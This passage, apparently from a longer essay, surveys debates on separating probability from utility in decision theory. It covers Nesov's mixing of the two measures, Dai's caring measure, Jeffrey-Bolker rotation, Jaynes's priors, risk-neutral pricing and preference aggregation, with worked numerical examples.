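The agent from the last section can be described by probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and utilities (0.4, 1, 2.5). Mixing gave another description of the same agent, with probabilities (0.44, 0.30, 0.26) and utilities of about (0.66, 1, 1.58). In both, the agent is indifferent between {2} and {1, 3}. Now suppose that the correct probabilities are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and that an AI substitutes them and leaves the utilities alone. With the first set of utilities, {1, 3} has expected utility (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2.5)/0.6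 = 1.1 and {2} has 1, so the AI would conclude that the agent "really" prefers {1, 3}. With the second set, {1, 3} has about 0.97 and {2} still has 1, so the AI would conclude that the agent "really" prefers {2}.

Nesov commented that the choice of representation was "not that interesting", because it doesn't change behaviour. Dai replied that it did matter for CEV, and that if it shouldn't, this seemed to be an argument against CEV. The example supports Dai, because two descriptions that lead to the same choices now can lead to different ones after someone edits one of the two parts of each.

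Dai also asked why human preferences have the mathematical structure of expected utility. That structure depends on independence, which Dai described as the condition that what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. He gave an example with three boxes. One contains an apple, another contains an orange, and the third costs a penny and contains one or the other, depending on a coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay for the third box, because its value is between those of the two fruits, less a penny. But an agent could prefer an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other to the same fruit in both. Dai said that such an agent has no belief about which of the two worlds is real.

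Yudkowsky had argued, in a somewhat different context, that people who violate independence would become "money pumps", accepting a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Dai was not convinced, because he thought becoming a money pump generally requires circular preferences, and preferences can violate independence without being circular.

### Proposed answers

One commenter gave a computational reason for the usual representation. An agent with a probability function and a utility function has to do "only half of the Bayesian updating" that an agent with two probability functions does. When the agent in the example learned that outcome 1 would not happen, p and q both changed but the utilities did not. This is a good reason to store P and U instead of P and Q. But it does not favour one P over another, because every mixed pair has its own utility function, which also stays fixed during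 updating.

The same comment gave a separate answer to that problem, which was that evolution should have favoured a common prior, with as many of the differences between people as possible moved into their utility functions. If you and I share a prior and you trust me, you can adopt my conclusions without reviewing my evidence. This might explain why human brains developed as they did. But requiring a common prior is usually too strict a rule for choosing among mixed pairs, because mixing leaves only one free number for each person, and two people's preferences will rarely allow exactly the same P.

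Tim Tyler offered a different evolutionary argument. He said that animals that pursue fixed biological goals leave more descendants, and that an animal that confused its values with its beliefs might "update" its values and lose them. Nesov's updating avoids this problem because it preserves the order of the remaining events, but an animal whose brain adjusts its motives and expectations together by some cruder rule could still lose its values.

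An example from the thread shows how hard it can be to tell beliefs from values. Suppose someone pokes a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, and it stops barking. Tyler held that the dog still values avoiding pain and has learned that barking leads to it. SilasBarta thought it more plausible that the connections leading to a "barking" neuron had weakened. That change is equally easy to describe as a new belief or a new value. SilasBarta also doubted Dai's starting point, suspecting that rationalists were generalising from their own conversations and that most people do not ordinarily separate beliefs from values.

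Nesov's own explanation was that the prior is the part of preference that people know how to formalise. Someone describes a problem precisely enough to give an automatic tool a complete set of probabilities. The tool produces a result, which the person then interprets using preferences they could never write down in full. In his view, we associate probability with knowledge because we understand it technically, and we call everything left over "utility". For example, a weather forecaster can calculate a 30% chance of rain without knowing whether you are a farmer or are planning a picnic.

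Dai asked why human preferences have the approximate independence that makes this extraction possible. Nesov attributed it to ignorance. He said we have no preferences about the positions of individual air molecules, for instance, because we cannot work out what difference they would make. Dai answered that limited information did not fully explain it, since a short pseudorandom program could generate preferences with little information and little independence. Nesov replied that even those preferences could not distinguish the states of the air molecules, but his reply does not explain why human preferences show so much more order than the program's.

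### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Another comment in that thread already treated some probabilities as a matter of values. Suppose you have just split into 1,000,001 copies, with a million in one hotel and one in another. The commenter said the probability that you are in the second hotel is negligible if you care about every copy equally, and 50% if you care about the two hotels equally.

Dai generalised this idea in December 2009, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. Probabilities are weights on possible worlds, and he listed four things that the weights might mean:

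- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai's main difficulty with all four was arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, one could assume that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, generated the history of the world from random input. But there are many such machines, they give different priors, and it is unclear which to use or what evidence could settle the choice. Saying that evolution gave us a prior doesn't help, because if evolution works like Bayesian updating, it must have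 started from a prior of its own.

Dai leaned towards the last reading, often called the *caring measure*, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. This reading also suited his own proposal, updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates its choices across possible worlds without first updating on what it has observed. But he acknowledged that it adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", where it may never be solved.

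A commenter asked what it means to care about a world to a given degree. One answer is in terms of bets. Someone who gives a die a 1/6 chance of landing on six would accept losing 1 in the worlds where it doesn't in order to gain more than 5 in the worlds where it does. On Dai's reading, the probability is just this exchange rate between worlds. Another reader asked whether the view made the observed frequencies of coin tosses meaningless. It doesn't have to, because past tosses still rule out worlds with a different record. The weights on the remaining worlds then determine how much the agent should prepare for the pattern to continue.

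One commenter thought that lumping probabilities in with utilities sounded "pretty close" to Nesov's post. Dai's proposal and Nesov's post both treat the prior as part of what an agent prefers, but neither implies the other. Nesov's algebra determines which pairs of measures fit the same ranking, and it works equally well if only one world exists. Dai's proposal is about what a given P means, and one can accept it without mixing P with another measure.

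### The wishful-thinking objection

A commenter objected that if probabilities measure only what we care about, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. The commenter asked why we shouldn't then choose a pleasant prior, under which everything turns out well, since there are presumably infinitely many worlds where it does. The commenter added that there are also worlds where success depends on how much of your skin you cover in red body paint, and saw no reason to give special attention to the simple, orderly ones.

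The reply in defence of Dai's view was that you don't choose your prior. You presumably care about worlds besides the ones that suit you and want to make those better too. You don't adopt the wishful prior for the same reason you don't change your utility function to give everything infinite utility. The reply also included a test, which was to ask whether you would start spending all your money on lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you wouldn't, you may already care more about simple worlds.

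The objector called this a good point but also cited memories of trying wishful thinking when younger and finding that it failed. Those memories rule out worlds in which wishing has always worked, but not worlds in which it starts working tomorrow, so one still needs a prior that gives the latter little weight.

The defence explains why most people cannot talk themselves into a wishful prior, but it does not show that someone who sincerely had one would be mistaken. On the caring view, a person who mostly cares about worlds where their ticket wins is right to buy it, and a critic can object only to what that person cares about. Anyone who thinks this person has misjudged the odds has a reason to reject the view. The lottery test cannot show which view is right, because someone who believes in a single real world and thinks it is probably orderly would also keep their money.

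Wishful thinking in this sense is different from mixing. When Nesov exchanged the roles of the two measures, the probability of the best of the three outcomes rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but its utility fell from 2.5 to 1.3, so the ranking stayed the same. A wishful thinker raises the probability to 0.5 but leaves the utility at 2.5. With the other two probabilities at 0.2 and 0.3, {1, 3} has an expected utility of 1.9, and an agent that was indifferent between {1, 3} and {2} now strongly prefers {1, 3}.

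## From 2018 to 2026: the geometric version and the dispute over what it shows

In July 2018 Abram Demski, who works on theories of rational agency, returned to Nesov's argument in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. Demski credited the idea entirely to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who had developed it from Nesov's argument years earlier but never written it up. Demski called the mixing of probability and utility "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation" because Jeffrey and Bolker had made a similar observation first.

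### Events as arrows

Nesov had drawn each event as an arrow with coordinates (P, Q), and the arrows of non-overlapping events add up to the arrow of their union. Garrabrant treated the arrows as the agent's preferences and the axes as an arbitrary way of describing them. One event is better than another if its arrow points further anticlockwise. The title of Demski's post is a pun on the complex plane, with P as the real part of an event and Q as the imaginary part.

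Any change to the picture that keeps the arrows in the same order doesn't change the agent's choices. Stretching the picture vertically changes only the unit of utility, adding a multiple of P to Q changes only its zero, and enlarging the whole picture only makes the probabilities add up to something other than 1. Rotating the picture also changes the relative probabilities of events. Every permitted change is a combination of these four.

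"Further anticlockwise" stops making sense if the arrows go all the way round the circle. Demski therefore requires all nonzero arrows to lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin. The direction at right angles to this line can serve as the probability axis, because every event with a nonzero arrow has a positive coordinate along it.

Usually more than one line fits. If utilities range from −1 to 1, all the arrows are within 45° of the horizontal, and one can rotate the picture by almost 45° either way before some probability reaches zero. If utilities are unbounded above and below, some arrows come arbitrarily close to vertical in both directions. Only one line then fits, which is the geometric form of Bolker's result that such an agent has a unique P. The line restores the difference between probability and utility, as one commenter thought, but only when no other line fits.

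Garrabrant preferred a different condition, that only the empty event has the coordinates (0, 0). This allows an infinitely good event, with zero probability but a positive Q, or an infinitely bad one, but not both, because the union of events at (0, 1/2) and (0, −1/2) would be at the origin. A commenter pointed out that the two conditions are only roughly equivalent unless one can split events with coin tosses that the agent doesn't care about. For example, the arrows (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −3) surround the origin, but no combination of them adds up to zero unless they are split.

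### Two paths and two worlds

In Demski's example, a traveller must take a left or a right path without knowing which of two worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a nasty swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. The four cases are equally probable.

A turn of θ anticlockwise gives P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ and Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ. Here are the results for 30°, with the new probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

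| Case | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the turn, going left has expected utility 0.25 and going right has −0.25. Afterwards, the values are about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. The difference between the paths grows from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to 16/11 (about 1.45) in Right World. Demski's post gives 0.9 for Right World, an error that does not affect the choice.

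In the traveller's beliefs, the path and the world are independent at first. After the turn, the probability of Left World is about 0.25 if the traveller goes left and 0.69 if the traveller goes right, oddly, as if choosing a path were evidence about the geography. Each world still has probability 1/2 overall, because both are neutral events.

Demski had no good intuitive explanation for this, but suggested that more extreme payoffs in Left World make up for the traveller's reduced control. There is a simpler explanation in the formula for P′. Since Q = P × U, the formula multiplies each probability by cos θ − U sin θ, which makes good outcomes less probable and bad ones more probable. The probability of Left World therefore falls for someone on the left path, where it is the good case, and rises for someone on the right path, where it is the bad case.

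A commenter could not see how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact, and wondered whether the picture was suitable for decisions. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird, but thought it was a "counterintuitive fact" and not a misuse of the picture. He added that axioms such as Savage's make rotation impossible, but only, in his opinion, by "cheating". In Savage's framework, the probabilities of states don't depend on what the agent does, and acts have no probabilities, so the framework can't express the rotated beliefs.

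Another reply in the thread suggests that this is not entirely cheating. If the traveller thinks that the worlds are equally likely and that the choice of path has no bearing on which is real, then "left path, Left World" and "left path, Right World" must be equally probable. Any turn, however small, makes them unequal, so the traveller's judgement that path and world are independent singles out the original description. This judgement is not part of the preference order, so the disagreement is about whether one may use anything besides preferences to find out what an agent believes.

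### Is rotation only a relabelling?

One reader suspected that the result was trivial. You can take any preference order, write down a utility function that fits it, split the function into a ratio and call the denominator "probability". Unsurprisingly, other ratios fit the same order. The reader saw no reason here to think that the denominator had anything to do with probability.

The reader underestimated how hard it is to find such a ratio. The numerator and denominator must both be additive over non-overlapping events, and a ranking that violates Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging axiom has no such ratio. But the reader had a point about the name. Q can be a probability measure too, so P doesn't represent the agent's beliefs just because it is one.

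Someone else in the thread preferred to start from beliefs, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes did. As this commenter remembered it, Jaynes acknowledged that probability and utility are on an equal footing in decision theory, but decided he could not turn this into a meaningful philosophy.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from a point that Nesov would accept. Once a statistician has the data, a model of how they arise and a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed), the choice between the remaining reasonable decisions depends only on the prior. Nesov concluded that choosing a prior is part of formalising preference, whereas Jaynes concluded that statisticians needed a better theory of priors. He demanded that two people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities, which should be "independent of the personality of the user". His main rule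 was to choose the distribution with *maximum entropy*, the most spread-out one that agrees with the information.

This rule gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3 if one knows nothing else about them. That prior cannot fit the agent in Nesov's last example, which prefers a to b but prefers "b or c" to "a or c". Nesov would say the uniform prior is wrong for this agent. A follower of Jaynes would ask what the agent knows that makes a less probable than b, and would criticise the ranking if the agent knows no such thing.

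Jaynes's approach would also remove the freedom to rotate, because rotation leaves only one number free and the probability of a single non-neutral event fixes it. But Jaynes did not claim to have a prior for every problem. The maximum-entropy rule needs information precise enough to test a proposed distribution against, and for continuous quantities its answer depends on how one chooses to measure them. He added a second method, based on symmetries, and claimed objectivity only for a certain class of problems.

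Jaynes also wrote, in a passage quoted in *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions*, that people with similar priors get on well because they see the world alike, while people with similar loss functions compete for the same things. This assumes that one can already tell priors from loss functions. If two people share a prior but differ in utility, mixing gives one of them a different prior without changing any of that person's choices.

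### Risk-neutral probabilities

A more sympathetic commenter compared rotation to a standard technique in finance. Suppose next year will bring a boom or a slump, each with probability 1/2, and the interest rate is zero. A share will be worth £120 in a boom and £60 in a slump. On average it will be worth £90, but it sells for £80 because investors dislike the risk. The price would also be £80 if investors didn't mind risk but gave the boom a probability of 1/3, since 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 60 = 80. The probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 are called *risk-neutral probabilities*.

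They are useful for pricing other assets. For example, a contract that pays £30 in a boom and nothing in a slump should cost 1/3 × 30 = £10. You can check this by borrowing £30 and buying half a share for £40, which costs you £10 now. In a boom the half share is worth £60, so you keep £30 after repaying the loan. In a slump it is worth £30, which only covers the loan.

The commenter noted that traders use these numbers every day and that the numbers "feel" like probabilities, but each is a product of probability and value. An extra pound is worth twice as much to these investors in a slump, when they are poorer, so the slump gets twice the weight.

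The comparison is loose, however. Rescaling each state by the value of a pound in it uses the freedom that Karni found in Savage's framework, whereas rotation allows only weights of the form cU + d. Rotation can still exchange risk aversion for pessimism in special cases, as another commenter worked out. For example, suppose an agent may win 0, 1 or 3 units of money, each with probability 1/3, and its utility is the amount won, M. A risk-averse agent with utility M/(1 + M) ranks all the events in the same way if it assigns these prizes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. It values large prizes less than the first agent does but considers them more likely. The commenter could not see how rotation could produce the risk-neutral probabilities of finance in general.

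The example also gives the critics some support. To judge whether the chance of a boom is 1/2 or 1/3, we can look at how often booms happen, and people in finance don't treat a share price as a forecast without correcting for risk.

### Averaging the preferences of several agents

Demski thought the arrows might be useful for groups. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the members of a group have the same beliefs, a weighted sum of their utilities can represent the group's preferences. Andrew Critch had shown that this fails when their beliefs differ, because the weights must then shift towards whoever predicts better. Demski suggested averaging the members' arrows instead, but had not worked out the details.

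The average does shift the weights. If two agents count equally and gave an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first agent's utilities get 80% of the weight once the event happens. But averaging can also overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose that Ann and Ben must choose between A and B:

| Option | Ann's P | Ann's U | Ben's P | Ben's U | U from averaged arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
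| B | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 8.2 |

Both prefer A, but the average favours B, because B's score comes mostly from Ann, whose utilities are higher. The problem disappears if Ann and Ben agree on how probable each option is, since the weights are then the same for both options. This fits Broome's theorem that a society respecting unanimous preferences must share certain probabilities with its members. The result also depends on which of the many equivalent pairs of measures represents each person's preferences, so the suggestion needs a rule for choosing a pair.

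### Expected values without a utility function

Demski later said that much of the point of the 2018 post was that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having an underlying utility function whose expectations give those values. In 2020 he developed this into an argument against utility functions, aimed at the view that utility is a computable function of complete descriptions of the universe, perhaps down to its particles. People find it hard to evaluate entire worlds, but they can compare events such as "I take the job" and "I stay here".

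He also gave an example in which the utility function is not computable. You get 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can stop if it finds a press, but otherwise it searches forever. The expected values can still be computed. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and probability 1/2^(t+1) to pressing it on day t. Your expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so you should press it.

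A reviewer on LessWrong was not persuaded, because the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms do not specify what language the propositions are in or how an agent should revise its values as it learns. The reviewer wanted a theory that did both, with proofs that it worked. Conditioning on an observation covers the simple cases, but not those in which an agent acquires new concepts or has not yet worked out what its beliefs imply. Demski hoped to fill the gap with *logical induction*, in which an agent's beliefs behave like prices in a market and become harder to exploit over time.

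The reviewer also changed the button example so that the button is pressed when a randomly chosen computer program halts. This process is easy to simulate, but no algorithm can compute the probability that a random program ever halts, so the expected utility is now uncomputable too. Demski's example works because of the particular beliefs he gave the agent.

Readers disagreed about which theory better describes human thought. One reported estimating how likely and how good an action's consequences are and then combining the two estimates, a process the Jeffrey-Bolker framework seemed to leave out. Another noticed no separation between beliefs and values while choosing between a video game, some work and playing the piano. For this reader, coming to value an activity less usually felt like learning that it would turn out differently.

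### Nesov's restatement and later defences of Jeffrey and Bolker

In 2022 Nesov fixed the broken formulas in his old post and restated its point using Demski's name for it. He wrote that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other, since both are data that determine a preference order. But once the preference is given, one is not free to replace its probabilities with others that conflict with it, however objective those seem.

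He limited this to cases where one starts with an agent's decision procedure, even an idealised one. If one has only a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, probability is "much more of its own thing". Jaynes's statistician, who has data to explain and may not yet know what anyone will use the answer for, is in roughly this position.

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defended the Jeffrey-Bolker framework for a different reason. They wanted a theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such a theory should include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about its own actions, and should not require the agent to rank things it considers impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement, because it gives the agent's acts no probabilities and requires the agent to rank even the most absurd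 ones.

Their expected utility is the same ratio as Nesov's. They treat it as a way of describing agents and leave open how an agent should choose, so a causal decision theorist can use it too. A commenter objected that Savage's theory could also cover an agent's own actions if one stretched the meanings of "state" and "consequence".

The question of uniqueness came up again in the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, where one reply described the framework's many possible probabilities as a built-in form of imprecision, which one could remove with unbounded utilities or, as Joyce does, with judgements of comparative probability. "Imprecision" is slightly misleading. In Demski's example, the probability of reaching the golden city can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, while the probability of Left World is exactly 1/2. The traveller may know equally little about both,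 and the probabilities differ in this way because the city is valuable and Left World is neutral.

Another commenter asked why one should derive probability from preference when one could start with both and assume Jeffrey's averaging formula. One can derive preferences from probabilities and utilities as well as the reverse, so Bolker's theorem does not show that preferences are more basic.

### Bets on distant planets

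Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, approached the problem through bets. He lists Wei Dai and Garrabrant among his influences, but his post does not build on Nesov's. He was dissatisfied with purely subjective probabilities because he thinks someone who gives a 50% chance to Bigfoot being in the next room is wrong in some important sense.

His first idea is that the odds at which you would bet either way on an event give your probability for it. Money makes a poor prize, though. If you are indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation and one that pays $10 if there is, this may only mean that $10 buys very little during hyperinflation. Chocolate can also be a poor prize, which he illustrates with Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. Each time, she chooses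 between getting chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting it with some independent probability p. If eating it twice and forgetting is twice as good as eating it once, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If the second, identical experience adds nothing, she is indifferent at about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's preferred prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. Hyperinflation has a probability of 10% for you if you are indifferent between getting the planet in the event of hyperinflation and getting it with an independent 10% chance. For everyday questions, he also assumes that we are not living in a simulation.

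Savage's method requires a prize to be worth the same whichever event occurs, and this is a careful way to meet that condition. But you can't confirm from preferences alone that the planet meets it. Suppose a planet adds 0.2 to utility whether things would otherwise have been worth 0 or 0.5. After a 30° turn like the one in Demski's example, the same planet adds about 0.30 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, though the agent's choices are the same. To use the bet, you must already have decided that the planet is equally valuable in both cases. That seems reasonable to decide about a distant planet and hyperinflation, and it is much easier than agreeing on a complete prior.

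Matolcsi thinks the method fails for stranger questions. If you bet on whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. If you bet on the number of alien civilisations, one more happy planet may matter less in a universe already full of life. In such cases he gives up on probabilities and asks which action leads to a better world by his values. One commenter replied that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is are different ideas, even if they lead to the same numbers.
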